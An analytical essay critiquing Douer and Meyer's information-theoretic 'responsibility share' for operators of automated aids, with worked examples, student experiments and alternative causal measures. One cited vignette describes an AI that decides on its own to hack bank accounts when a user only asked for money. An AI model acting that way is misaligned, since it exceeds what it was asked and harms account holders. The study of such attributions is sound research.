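An operator and an aid that are equally accurate don't always share the uncertainty equally. When both are good, the aid's answer changes the odds a lot, so the operator gives it about as much weight as her own evidence. If both are poor, the aid's answer barely changes the odds, so she relies mostly on her own evidence and her decisions are hard to predict from the aid's record. A weapon with a bad sensor and an operator with a bad view could therefore give her a 70% share of the uncertainty, while improving both would lower it to 50%, but the higher share is no reason to prefer the first design.

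The bottom row resembles the cheese factory studied by Douer and colleagues, where alerts were so reliable that an operator's doubts could never outweigh one. The operator's share becomes negligible even when the weapon is far less accurate than those alerts, as long as it is much better than the operator. This helps designers, who can often estimate that an aid is two or three times as sensitive as its operators without knowing either sensitivity exactly.

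The assumption that the operator's errors are unrelated to the aid's is less plausible for some weapons than for others. Douer and Meyer have in mind an operator who looks at an object through a camera while the aid analyses, say, its radar signature. In the loitering munition's approval design, the operator sees a close-up from the same camera as the software. A tarpaulin that makes a lorry look like a tank to the software might well make it look like a tank to her. Her evidence would then add less than her d' suggests, and a rational operator would probably have an even lower share than the table gives.

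### When the operator and the designer value errors differently

The calculation so far assumes that the aid's criterion reflects the operator's priorities, and the result changes if it doesn't. The designer sets the criterion, and she may regard a missed target as a serious failure, while the operator cares much more about not hitting a civilian vehicle. They could also disagree about how common targets are, which has the same effect in the model.

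Douer and Meyer examined an aid three times as sensitive as the operator. When the two had similar criteria, her share was below 10%. It rose to 40–50% when her criterion was more than ten times as strict or as lenient as the aid's, even though the aid was far better at telling targets from noise.

Their model shows how this happens with an aid that has a d' of 3, an operator who has a d' of 1, and 1,000 objects, of which 200 are targets. The aid recommends attacking 176 of the targets and 27 objects that are not targets. An operator who shares the designer's values would reject one or two of these 203 recommendations, and her share would be about 2%. If she instead considers a wrongful attack so bad that her β is 20 times as high, the aid's recommendation is only enough to make her decision depend on her own evidence. She then approves about 76 of the 203 attacks, and her share is about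 50%. The system hits 3 wrong objects instead of 27, but it attacks only 73 of the 200 targets.

Her eyesight is the same in both versions. Her share is higher because the aid applies the designer's standard for how likely an object must be to count as a target, and hers is stricter. The model gives her a share of 50% whether or not her refusals are an improvement, which depends on whose values are right. If the designer set the criterion too low, her refusals are what an army would want from a person in the loop, but if she fears mistakes too much, they waste most of what a very good sensor can do.

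Such disagreements matter most when the aid is only somewhat better than the operator. When Douer and Meyer made the aid 1.5 times as sensitive as the operator, with neither sensitivity high, her share varied more with the difference in criteria. When the operator was three times as sensitive as the aid, her share was very high regardless of the two criteria.

### Approval, veto and time

The weapon operator's share is the same whether she is in the loop or on the loop, because the model does not include time. She combines the same answer from the aid with the same evidence and applies the same two cutoffs, so the table of recommendations and actions is identical. When d' is 2.3 for the aid and 1 for the operator, her share is 11% in both arrangements.

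Douer and Meyer conclude that the difference between the two "is not always as substantial as commonly perceived". This gives reason to doubt that requiring a person's approval, instead of letting her veto an action, automatically gives her more control.

But the two arrangements give different results if the operator sometimes misses a deadline. Suppose she fails to respond in one case out of ten, at random, and that the weapon does not attack an object classified as noise when she doesn't respond. The aid recommends about 199 attacks per 1,000 objects, so she misses about 20 of them. With approval, the weapon does not attack any of these 20 objects, of which about 15 are targets and 5 are not. With a veto, it attacks all 20. The share, calculated from what the weapon does, is now about 21% with approval and 10% with a veto.

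The operator's share is twice as large under the approval arrangement, but she exercises no more judgment. The extra uncertainty comes from her lapses, which count towards her share just as slips of the finger do. The arrangements do differ in safety, and an army might choose approval because it wants the weapon to hold fire when nobody is paying attention, but the share reflects that difference only by mislabelling it.

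Time pressure can also affect both arrangements in the same way, by giving the operator less time to look. If haste reduced her d' from 1 to 0.5 and she still answered every time, her optimal cutoffs would move so far apart that her share would drop from 11% to about 0.2%. Her best policy would be to approve practically everything the aid recommended. The ten-second limit in the loitering munition could easily have this kind of effect, but nobody can say how large it would be without testing operators.

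Douer and Meyer want to extend the model by measuring how much information passes between the parts of the system per second and including a limit on how much a person can process in that time. Until someone does this, a designer can allow for deadlines more crudely by having operators classify objects under the real time limit, measuring their sensitivity and how often they fail to respond, and calculating the share for each arrangement from those figures. She would also have to record missed deadlines separately from decisions, because she could otherwise mistake an inattentive operator for an influential one.

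## What people did in the experiments

In two laboratory studies at Tel Aviv University, Douer and Meyer compared the model's predictions for a rational operator with what people did. They used the same defect rate and payoffs as the worked example, so the example's figures apply directly.

### Judging rectangles with an aid

In the first study, 60 students, most of them in engineering, played the role of a factory quality inspector. Each item appeared on a screen as a rectangle, and defective items tended to have taller rectangles. A small square above the rectangle was red if the aid classified the item as defective and green if it didn't. The student clicked "Accept" or "Reject" and immediately learned whether the choice was correct and how many points it earned. The rectangle appeared in a different place each time so that nobody could mark a cutoff on the screen with a finger.

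Douer and Meyer set the students' detection sensitivity (d') by varying how much the heights of sound and defective items overlapped. Half of the students were weak judges (d' of 1) and half were strong judges (d' of 2.3). Every student worked with both a weak aid (d' of 1) and a strong aid (d' of 2.3). With each aid, they judged 50 items mainly for practice and another 50 for their score. Everyone received 40 shekels, and a higher score improved a student's chance of winning 100 more.

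The measured share in the table is the responsibility share calculated from the aid's classifications and the students' actual decisions. The combined d' measures how well the student and the aid together distinguished defective items from sound ones.

| Student | Aid | Predicted share | Measured share | Best possible combined d' | Actual combined d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
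| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.6 |

As the model predicts, students relied more on the strong aid than on the weak one, and strong judges relied less on either aid than weak judges did. In three of the four combinations, the measured share was within 13 points of the prediction. But for weak judges with a strong aid, it was almost four times the prediction.

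### Why the weak judges kept too large a share

An ideal weak judge would overrule the strong aid less than once in 50 items. The students overruled it much more often because they adjusted their cutoffs too little in response to its answers. The two cutoffs should have been 3.9 standard deviations apart, but on average they were 2.0 apart. In the worked example, the operator who moved her cutoffs half the ideal distance had a share of 48%, close to the students' 46%.

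The students' larger share made the results worse. The aid alone had a d' of 2.3, or roughly 87.5% of items classified correctly, while the students and the aid together reached only 2.0, or roughly 84%. The students would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and copying the colour of the square, although they still did far better than the 69% they could have managed without an aid. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a similar model and reaches the same general conclusion, that accepting more advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person and can harm them when it is less accurate.

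Douer and Meyer attribute the gap to overconfidence, arguing that the weak judges overestimated their own ability compared with the aid's. The students' ratings only partly support this. In the second study, weak judges rated the strong aid's ability 5.9 out of 7 and their own 4.1, so they evidently knew the aid was better. They may not have known how much weight to give it, since few people would guess cutoffs as extreme as the ideal ones.

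They could hardly have learned this from their scores, because distrusting the aid lowered their scores by about four points per 50 items, and luck alone would typically change a score by about six. Douer and Meyer may also have encouraged the students to keep checking by telling them that their task was to rate and compare two aids the factory was thinking of buying. The studies can't separate these explanations, which call for different remedies. Feedback on their own accuracy might help overconfident operators, but the others wouldn't learn from it how far to move their cutoffs.

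### An aid that flags almost everything

In the second study, 30 students with a d' of 1 worked with two aids that each had a d' of 2.3. One was the same as the strong aid in the first study, and its criterion matched the students' payoffs. The other had a very lenient criterion (a β of 0.03), which would suit payoffs that penalized missed defects far more heavily than the students' did. It flagged 99.6% of defective items, but also 65% of sound ones. Of the items it passed, 99% were sound, but only 51% of the items it flagged were defective.

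The model predicts that weak judges should have a share of 12% with the matching aid and 73% with the lenient one, although the two aids are equally good at telling items apart. The students' measured shares were 43% and 85%. The share was higher with the lenient aid, as predicted, which counts in the model's favor because the prediction isn't obvious. The gap between the measured 43% and the predicted 12% also confirms that the model's large error in the first study was not due to chance.

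The 85% is fairly close to the prediction, but the students used the lenient aid badly. Their sensitivity (d') with the aid was 1.0, no better than without any aid, when 1.4 was possible. They responded almost correctly to the items it flagged. They should also have accepted practically all the items it passed, but their average cutoff implies that they rejected about 14% of the sound ones.

The aid passed only about a fifth of all items, so this mistake has little effect on the share. Douer and Meyer consider it an advantage that their measure, unlike the distance between cutoffs, accounts for how often each kind of answer occurs. That is reasonable for describing an average contribution, but a manager who looked only at the share would not discover that her staff were rejecting good items the aid had cleared.

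### A correlation of 0.98

The predicted and measured shares have a correlation of 0.98 across the six group averages from the two studies. Douer and Meyer conclude that the model generally predicts behaviour quite accurately and that its only large error is for weak judges with a much better aid.

A correlation shows how closely the data points follow a straight line, whatever its slope, so it can be high even when the predicted shares are far from the measured ones. Here, the measured share rises by only about 0.58 percentage points for each percentage point in the predicted share. The predictions range from 12% to 87%, but the measured shares range only from 43% to 85%.

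The model is therefore much better at ranking these situations than at predicting the shares. Its predictions were wrong by 17 points on average, and by more than 30 for weak judges with the strong, matching aid. Averaging also hides differences between students, so the correlation is weak evidence of how well the model would predict what a particular operator will do.

Douer and Meyer conclude that a person in the loop with a far better system will almost inevitably have a small share. An ideal operator would, but the students who came closest to this situation had shares of 43% and 46%. Real shares may become small when the aid is three or four times as sensitive as the person, instead of 2.3 times, but Douer and Meyer did not test such an aid.

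### How much people thought they contributed

After working with each aid, the students rated three statements about their own contribution, such as whether they had relied more on the aid than on themselves. Douer and Meyer combined the answers into a score from 1 to 7, with higher scores for a larger contribution. Weak judges' scores were 4.3 with the weak aid and 2.5 with the strong one, and strong judges' scores were 4.9 and 3.9. In the second study, the scores were 4.2 with the lenient aid and 2.3 with the matching one.

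These scores correlate at 0.94 with the measured shares, and Douer and Meyer conclude that people judged their contribution quite accurately. But they rescaled both sets of numbers before comparing them, so the result shows that students knew when they contributed more but doesn't show that they knew how much they contributed. The scores follow the predicted shares slightly more closely, with a correlation of 0.98, though six averages are too few to conclude much from the difference.

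Students may have based their answers on how good the aid seemed. Douer and Meyer's statistical analysis suggests this, because the students' opinion of the aid accounted for more of the change in their scores than their measured share did. A student who judged poorly but noticed that the aid was good could then say she had relied on it heavily, even though she had often overruled it.

The three statements are about reliance and contribution and don't mention responsibility. Students also rated a separate statement, that a human aided by the system "remains responsible for the classification process". Weak judges with the strong aid gave this an average of 4.3, compared with 2.5 for their own contribution. Answers to different statements aren't directly comparable, and after rescaling them Douer and Meyer found no real difference between how students judged themselves and how they judged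 another person. Still, it is consistent to think that an inspector contributed little (causal responsibility) but is responsible anyway because the inspection is her job (role responsibility).

### Watching someone else work

People who judge an operator have usually not done the task themselves. Douer and Meyer (2020), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, examined what difference this makes. They recruited 30 pairs of engineering students. One student in each pair, the actor, did the rectangle task as a weak judge, with the weak aid and with the strong aid. The other sat behind and watched, and the two could not talk.

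The actors' measured share was 81% with the weak aid, compared with a predicted 69%, and 49% with the strong aid, compared with a predicted 12%. They were the third group of weak judges to keep far too large a share when they had a strong aid.

The paper also reports that, with the strong aid, the actors accepted 15% of the defective items the aid had correctly flagged and rejected 10% of the sound items it had correctly passed. An ideal weak judge would make each of these errors less than 1% of the time. Together with the actors' other decisions, these rates mean that they overruled the aid in about 15% of cases and were wrong in roughly 70% of those. On 1,000 items, they would earn about 540 points, compared with 700 for the aid alone and 260 for a weak judge alone.

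Actors and observers then separately rated how much the actor had contributed. The actors' ratings averaged 4.5 with the weak aid and 2.5 with the strong one, while the observers' ratings averaged 4.2 and 3.1. Both groups noticed that the actor contributed less with the strong aid, but the observers saw a smaller difference. The observers also thought the actor had relied on the strong aid only slightly more than on the weak one, while the actors said they had relied on it much more.

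Douer and Meyer connect this with the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's actions by their character or ability and neglect their circumstances. They suspect that a distant manager would be even more biased than an attentive observer. The observers weren't consistently harsher, though. With the weak aid, they judged the actors slightly less responsible than the actors judged themselves, and averaged over both aids, the judgments of observers and actors did not differ significantly.

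It is also unclear whose ratings were closer to the truth. The actors did keep about half of the uncertainty with the strong aid, so the observers may have been right to give them more credit than they gave themselves. The actors were also biased, because they rated their ability above the weak aid's when the two were equal by design.

### The cheese factory

Douer and colleagues also studied blame in the control room of the cheese factory. They had calculated that the operator's share of responsibility there was zero, because an ideal operator obeys every alert that a milk container is empty. They described three incidents to five employees: an operator, a shift supervisor, a production line worker, the quality assurance manager and the chief financial officer.

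In the first incident, an operator alone in the control room on a busy morning obeyed a false alert and flushed a full container, which ruined 2,000 litres of milk and cost 10,000 shekels. The operator who took part thought this was mostly correct and that the operator in the story had little responsibility for the loss, because the alerts are reliable and many arrive every day. The supervisor held the operator in the story fully responsible, and the other three participants gave ratings similar to the supervisor's.

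The second incident caused a smaller loss, 2,000 shekels, and the container had been filling the production line for some hours, so it could plausibly have been empty. The supervisor and the two managers now considered the operator only partly responsible, but the line worker's judgment did not change. In the third, the operator doubted an alert and went to check. The alert was correct, and the 15-minute delay cost 750 shekels. Most of the five approved of the check, although the model's ideal operator would not have made it. The supervisor, the financial officer and the line worker still held the operator responsible for the cost, as they had when the operator obeyed an alert.

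Douer and colleagues warn that organisations may blame operators who rightly trusted a machine. They also call the answers anecdotal because there was only one person per role. The worry is reasonable and fits Elish's account of moral crumple zones, but these ratings are not good evidence that the staff were mistaken, because a share of zero is an average over all alerts, while the staff judged one alert that they knew to be false.

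The shift supervisor also had a specific reason. In the story, the supervisor had filled that container half an hour earlier, and the operator could have called to ask. A full container lasts four hours on average, so the answer would have shown that the alert was almost certainly false. The model doesn't include the option of calling, and it treats an operator's own impression as 90% reliable however recently someone filled the container. But the control room gets about 144 of these alerts a day, nearly all correct, so nobody could call about every one. It is still fair to ask whether the operator should have called about this one, and we can't settle that from a share of zero.

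Douer and colleagues did not record how the factory's operators respond to alerts. If the operators sometimes climb up to check, their actual share could be above zero, as the students' was.

### Whom outsiders blame

Other studies find that outsiders sometimes hold a person less responsible when a machine does more, but that sometimes the machine's role seems to make little difference. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants primarily blamed the driver for a crash, even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid it. They rated the driver, the vehicle and the manufacturer separately, so they could have blamed the vehicle or the manufacturer instead.

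In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave participants a story about an AI that hacks bank accounts. When the user had told the AI to make money by hacking, participants rated the user's causal role at 82 out of 100 and the AI's at 62. When the user had only asked for money and the AI chose to hack, they rated the user at 51 and the AI at almost 80. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, participants read stories about a legal decision, and the responsibility they assigned to the human fell from 5.6 to 3.9 out of 7 as the AI's involvement grew.

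One possible reason for the difference is that the people had different duties. A driver has a duty to watch the road and take over, and the factory's operator to choose the right response to an alert, but the user who asked for money had no duty to supervise the AI. If this explanation is right, outsiders may be judging role responsibility even when researchers ask them about causes, and showing them a calculated share would not necessarily change their minds.

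### Overseers with only one option

An interface can also directly reduce a person's contribution by limiting the actions she can take. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects how responsible people feel. Their 274 online participants watched ten videos of an autonomous delivery drone, each leading to a critical situation such as bad weather. In each situation, participants saw six possible actions and had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

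A simulated AI greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe. Depending on their group, participants could choose from six actions, four, two or only one. In the first nine videos, the AI never greyed out the right action, so participants with a single option always had the right one. In the tenth video, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how far they agreed that they were responsible for the crash.

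People with one option felt less responsible than those in each of the other groups. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had known less about what was going on. The groups with two, four and six options did not differ significantly, so felt responsibility dropped only when people had no choice left, rather than declining gradually as the AI took over more of the choice.

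The participants with one option were formally humans in the loop, since they could reject the action the AI had left them, but they did so in only 22 of 700 decisions. Their decisions were faster and more accurate than everyone else's. Reducing the options from six to two did not significantly improve accuracy. In this experiment, performance improved only when participants had one option, which was also when they felt less responsible.

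Faas and colleagues suggest that designers can remove unsuitable options without reducing felt responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. They warn against pseudo-choices, which look like real alternatives but can't change the result. In their last video, no action would have prevented the crash, yet participants who could pick between several useless actions felt more responsible for it than those who had only one. An organisation could therefore make its overseers feel responsible without giving them any influence.

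The participants were not trained overseers, and no real drone could crash. A professional who had seen hundreds of such situations might recognise a useless set of options and feel less responsible.

### Trained operators and current AI

Professionals might behave differently from the students for several reasons. Douer and Meyer used the rectangles to fix how well the students could tell the items apart, so experience could not improve that ability. The students learned within seconds whether each decision was correct, whereas a loan clerk may wait years to find out. A trained operator may know an aid's weaknesses from long use, or may never have seen it make an error. Professionals whose employers or instructors train them to trust a system, as the Patriot crews were trained to, would tend to have a smaller share than the students' behaviour suggests.

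The students also worked with items of which 40% were defective, because Douer and Meyer needed many defects to get stable results in a short experiment. Douer and Meyer expect people to become complacent and contribute less when real problems are rare. In many control rooms, then, people may rely on the aid too much, whereas the students relied on it too little.

Evidence from other tasks supports both possibilities. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that found people more often rely on AI too little than too much. It also cites a study in which physicians changed correct diagnoses of medical images to match an AI's wrong suggestions. The more general pattern seems to be that people combine their own judgment with a machine's imperfectly. According to *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that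 people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, particularly in making decisions. In one case, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. The weak judges with the strong aid also fit this pattern.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots that explain their answers, rather than an aid that only shows a red or green square. In the study, 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with help from either OpenAI's GPT-4o or a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8b. The help raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points, but they gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. GPT-4o alone would have done better than people using it. Both models are old by now, but the result suggests that people can distrust an aid that is more accurate than they are even when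 it explains its answers.

In the student experiments, Douer and Meyer made the aid's errors independent of the student's, so giving the aid too little weight could only do harm. But a person and a chatbot may both rely on the same textbook explanation, and a person who doesn't notice this counts the same evidence twice. Kong and colleagues show that some distrust can then improve accuracy, because it partly cancels the double counting. An operator of a modern system might therefore be right to depart from its advice more often than is optimal in a model with independent errors.

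## Where the share and real influence come apart

The experiments compared predicted shares with measured ones, but both come from the same formula, so the comparison can't show whether the formula measures influence. That is easier to judge by applying the formula to operators whose influence is obvious. Douer and Meyer do not discuss the operators described here. The figures come from putting each operator's behaviour into the simple version of their formula, which takes the uncertainty about her decisions that remains once the aid's answers are known and divides it by the total uncertainty about her decisions.

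### Extreme operators

In the factory from the worked example, 40% of items are defective, and an aid with a d' of 2.3 classifies 87.5% of items correctly on its own. An operator who decides each item by tossing a coin gets half of them right, but her share is 100% because the aid's answers don't help predict her choices.

One can defend this result, because causal responsibility isn't the same as good judgement. The coin-tosser does determine what happens to each item, and the aid plays no part when she rejects a sound one. But this defence limits what a high share can prove. Douer and Meyer offer the share as an estimate of how meaningful a person's involvement is, on the premise that meaningful control "requires the human to have some causal responsibility for the outcomes". That premise makes causal responsibility necessary for meaningful control but not sufficient, and the coin-tosser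 has all of the responsibility without meaningful control.

Suppose an electrician accidentally swaps the aid's red and green lights. An operator notices and starts doing the opposite of whatever the lights indicate. Anyone with a record of the lights can predict all her decisions, so her share is 0. A colleague who obeyed the lights would also have a share of 0, but would get 12.5% of items right, while she gets 87.5%. The best defense of the share is that the factory could replace her by swapping the wires back, so she contributes nothing that only a person could supply, which a designer may well want to know. Until someone fixes the wiring, though, the factory's results depend heavily on which of the two is on duty.

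The share is undefined for an operator who rejects every item, whatever the aid's answer. Her decisions have no uncertainty, so the formula gives 0/0. A designer can't assign her a value by looking at operators who are almost like her. Someone who rejects 999 items in 1,000 and picks the exception at random has a share of 100%, while someone who rejects 999 in 1,000 because she obeys an aid that flags 999 has a share of 0. The share measures variation, and there is none here, but an operator who refuses every attack on principle has still decided what the weapon does.

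A more practical problem is that an operator's share can be tiny even when her rare vetoes matter a great deal. Suppose a weapon's aid recommends attacking half of the objects it finds, and the operator vetoes 1 in 1,000 of those recommendations and otherwise follows the aid. The uncertainty about her decisions is 0.0114 bits after a recommendation to attack and 0 after a recommendation not to. The average is 0.0057 bits, out of a total of almost exactly 1 bit, so her share is about 0.6%. If the objects she vetoes are friendly aircraft like the Tornado, she may save dozens of lives. An operator who vetoes the same number of attacks at random has the same share.

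Her 0.6% share is a reasonable average over all cases, since she changes what the weapon does only once in 2,000 objects, but it doesn't measure how much those changes matter. Calculating her share for friendly aircraft alone doesn't solve this if she saves every one of them. The weapon then never attacks a friendly aircraft, so there is no uncertainty about what it does to them, and the formula gives 0/0 again.

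### An operator who is never wrong

The most damaging case for the formula is an operator at the factory who never makes a mistake. She ignores the aid, rejects every defective item and accepts every sound one. Switching the aid off would not change any of her decisions, so one would expect her share to be 100%.

The share is about 55%. She rejects 40% of items, so the total uncertainty about her decision is 0.971 bits. The aid is usually right too, so its answers help to predict hers. When it flags an item, there is an 82% chance that the item is defective and that she will reject it, and when it passes an item, the chance is 9%. Once the aid's answer is known, an average of 0.531 bits remains, and 0.531/0.971 is 0.55.

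Her share depends entirely on the quality of a machine she doesn't use:

| Sensitivity (d') of the ignored aid | Infallible operator's share |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97% |
| 1 | 89% |
| 2.3 | 55% |
| 3 | 36% |

This contradicts a general result in the 2018 paper. Douer and Meyer claim that as the operator's sensitivity grows relative to the aid's, her share approaches 100%. They are right that a rational operator who is far better than the aid relies on her own evidence. But in their proof they conclude from this that her decisions are independent of the aid's answers. That doesn't follow, because two people who take the same exam without speaking will still give many of the same answers if both know the subject.

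As the operator approaches perfection, her decisions become identical to the true state of each item. Her share therefore tends to the fraction of the uncertainty about the true state that the aid leaves unresolved:

limit of the share = H(true state | aid's answer) / H(true state)

The share is 100% only if the aid's answers contain no information about the items. So the claim that the share approaches 100% as the person becomes far more sensitive than the aid holds only if the aid's sensitivity approaches zero, not just its ratio to the person's.

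The mistake is hard to see in the paper's plotted results because they include no sensitivity above 3. Within that range, an aid less than a third as sensitive as the operator has a d' of at most 1, and with so weak an aid even an infallible weapon operator would have a share of about 92%. The paper's practical rule, that an operator three times as good as the aid has nearly all the responsibility, is roughly right for the systems it covers, but it would fail for an excellent aid paired with an even better operator.

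Douer and Meyer answer that the share measures only the person's "unique" contribution. The aid's answers already contain 45% of the information in the infallible operator's decisions, so only the other 55% is hers alone. This is coherent, but then the 45% isn't the aid's alone either. Once her decisions are known, no uncertainty about the action remains, so the same formula applied to the aid gives it a unique share of 0. The two unique shares add up to 55%, and the rest is information that both of them had. Read this way, the measure can't "divide causal responsibility between humans and machines", which the paper also claims it does.

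### Dependence without influence

Statisticians had described the general problem before the responsibility share existed. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2012) examines several measures of how strongly one variable influences another and gives simple cases where each goes wrong. Two of these cases closely resemble those of the operators above.

Statistical dependence can differ from influence in two ways. First, two variables with a common cause can depend on each other statistically although neither influences the other. This is true of the infallible operator and the aid, because the condition of the item determines her decision and strongly affects the aid's answer. Second, a variable can copy another and strongly influence a third. Anyone who already knows the copied variable learns nothing more about the third from the copy, so a measure based on extra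 information gives the copy an influence of zero. The choice of an operator who obeys the aid is a copy of the aid's answer, and the choice of one who reverses it is a copy with the sign changed. For an operator with the final say, the numerator of the responsibility formula is such a measure, because it is the extra information her choice gives about the action once one knows the aid's record.

Janzing and colleagues instead propose imagining that the link between the two variables is cut and measuring how much the system's behaviour would change. This works well for many systems, but it doesn't fix the factory's measure. Every action passes through the operator's decision, so cutting that link would disrupt them all, and even an operator who copied every answer would get the maximum score. A rule that only requires a human in the loop has the same weakness.

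A table of recommendations and decisions may not be enough to determine real influence. In the parcel depot, the aid recommended opening half the parcels and the operator departed from 10% of its recommendations, for a share of 0.47. Two different operators could produce that record. One follows the aid on 90% of parcels and deliberately reverses it on a random 10%. The other follows it on 80% and decides the remaining 20% herself, agreeing with the aid by chance on half of them. If the aid had made the opposite recommendation about a parcel, the first operator's action would always have changed, while the second's would have changed only 80% of the time.

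The formula measures statistical dependence between the aid's record and the action. Whether it also measures influence depends on how the operator decides, which the record may not contain. A low share is therefore not enough to show that a person lacks influence, which matters for Douer and Meyer's case against the policies. They infer causation from dependence by assuming that whatever the aid's record leaves unexplained must come from the person. Even if that is true, it doesn't follow that whatever the record does explain came from the aid.

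### What a unique contribution could be

Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2020) later gave the idea of a unique contribution a firmer basis in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*. In their opening example, train B has to wait for train A, and train C has to wait for train B, so if A is late, B and C will be late too. B's intrinsic contribution to C's delay is only the delay that B adds, excluding any delay it inherited from A.

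Janzing and colleagues also describe three people who each add a section to a document in turn. Each person's intrinsic contribution is one section. But the last author could also have changed the other two sections, so in another sense she had the most influence. If she finds an error in the first section, she can blame the first author for writing it and the second for not correcting it. Janzing and colleagues consider both senses valid. An operator who approves an aid's recommendations is in the last author's position, because she may have been able to change all of them even if she added nothing.

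The obedient operator and the one who reverses the lights each apply a fixed rule to what they receive and add no variation of their own, just as a train that is late only because the one before it was late adds no delay of its own. This is the best defence of giving both operators a share of 0.

The defence doesn't extend to the rest of the responsibility share. Calculating intrinsic contributions requires listing every independent source of variation, which in the factory includes the items themselves. The infallible operator's decisions follow entirely from the condition of the items, so the items account for all the variation and her intrinsic contribution is 0, while the coin-tosser's intrinsic contribution is 100%. This describes consistently where variation comes from, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whom to employ. The responsibility share lies between the two senses, because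 what the operator learned about an item counts towards her share unless the aid had learned it too.

The result also depends on the order of the calculation. Douer and Meyer always take the aid's record first and give the person what is left. Janzing and colleagues argue that a contribution usually depends on what one already knows, so they avoid choosing an arbitrary order by averaging over every possible one. This average is called a Shapley value. In the parcel example, the operator reverses 10% of recommendations at random. Someone who learns only which parcels she will reverse still can't tell whether any of them will be opened, so her contribution is 0. For someone who already knows the recommendations, learning which ones she will reverse resolves 0.47 of the uncertainty. The average is 0.23 for her and 0.77 for the aid, and these figures do add up to 1. Neither 0.47 nor 0.23 is wrong,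 but a designer who wanted to divide responsibility would have more reason to use 0.23.

### What would have happened otherwise

A different approach bases a person's responsibility on what her choice changed. Her responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes that would have made her choice decisive. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, illustrate this with an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the winner's voters has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one vote could be decisive, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6.

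This measure handles some of the extreme operators much better. The operator who reverses the lights has a responsibility of 1 for every item, since a different choice by her would have changed what happened to it. The same is true of the infallible operator and the one who rejects everything. Unfortunately, it is also true of the operator who obeys every answer without looking and of the hurried bank clerk, because anyone with the final say could have changed the outcome. The measure is more useful when several people or machines can each produce the outcome. If a weapon fires when either of two operators approves, and both approve, each has a responsibility of 1/2.

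In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers discusses a more extreme version of the same case. Two assassins shoot a victim at the same moment, and either bullet would have been fatal. Neither could have prevented the death, yet each is clearly responsible for it. If two assassins always shot together and one were treated as the aid, the other would have a responsibility share of 0.

The number of changes also doesn't measure how large or likely they are. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) considers one voter with a single vote and another who controls 1,000. If the second voter could have split those votes evenly, only one change would make the single vote decisive, so the first voter has a responsibility of 1/2. The result depends on whether someone judges such a split to be a realistic possibility.

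Douer and Meyer object that the 1/(N + 1) rule leaves out chance and that it suits people and machines that substitute for each other better than ones that work together. These are fair reasons not to use it as a design tool by itself. But Chockler and Halpern already account for uncertainty with a measure called the degree of blame. It is the average responsibility a person would expect to have, given what she knew or should have known before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

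The hurried clerk and the careful one also differ in what they know. Both caused the refusals they confirmed, but only the careful one could see which refusals were wrong. Beckers treats knowledge as a separate condition for responsibility. To be responsible for an outcome, a person must have had control over the action, the action must have caused the outcome, and the person must have believed that some other action would have avoided responsibility for it. The responsibility share captures at most part of the causal condition.

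A veto that nobody uses counts as influence only if influence includes what a person could have done. *Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation* (2021) proposes measuring a person's influence by how much the probability of an outcome could vary with the strategy she chooses. The weapon operator who vetoes 1 attack in 1,000 could have stopped all of them or none, so by this measure she has a great deal of influence over whether the weapon attacks. This fits the intuition that an emergency brake matters even when nobody pulls it.

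Janzing and colleagues give an example that favors measuring actual influence over potential influence. The driver of a bank's money transporter could steal the money and so affect the bank's revenue, but an economist would ignore this unless such thefts happened fairly often. The argument is less convincing for a veto. Stealing isn't part of the driver's job, whereas an army gives an operator a veto to use when something goes wrong, and she may not have used it because nothing has. But an operator who has no idea when to stop an attack has just as wide a range of possible strategies as one who does. Measuring potential influence would therefore overstate her role, although measuring actual influence can understate the role of someone who has had no reason to intervene.

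Perhaps no single measure gets all these cases right. *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures* (Karimian, Khan and Lesperance, 2026) formalises causal responsibility, which concerns what an agent actually caused, and strategic responsibility, which roughly concerns what the agent had the power to bring about or prevent. It proves that the two kinds, and a combination of them, apply to different sets of cases. The assassins and the unused veto are informal examples of the same difference.

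### Comparing the operator with an alternative

Another way to ask what a person changed is to name an alternative and compare the results. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, do this for systems in which a person and an AI share decisions. They choose a bad outcome, such as a wrong diagnosis, and a reference action. The blameworthiness of an action is the amount by which it raises the probability of the bad outcome compared with the reference:

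blameworthiness = P(bad outcome, given the action) − P(bad outcome, given the reference action)

If the difference is negative, they set it to 0. They also allow a discount if the action saves time or money.

Obeying the aid is a natural baseline for judging an operator in the factory. The table shows each operator's effect on correct decisions and keeps negative differences. A positive figure means that she improves the results. The lights are wired correctly in every row.

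| Operator | Departs from the aid | Responsibility share | Correct decisions | Compared with obeying the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the aid | 0% | 0% | 87.5% | No change |
| Reverses the aid | 100% | 0% | 12.5% | −75 points |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 100% | 50% | −37.5 points |
| Rejects every item | 57.5% | Undefined | 40% | −47.5 points |
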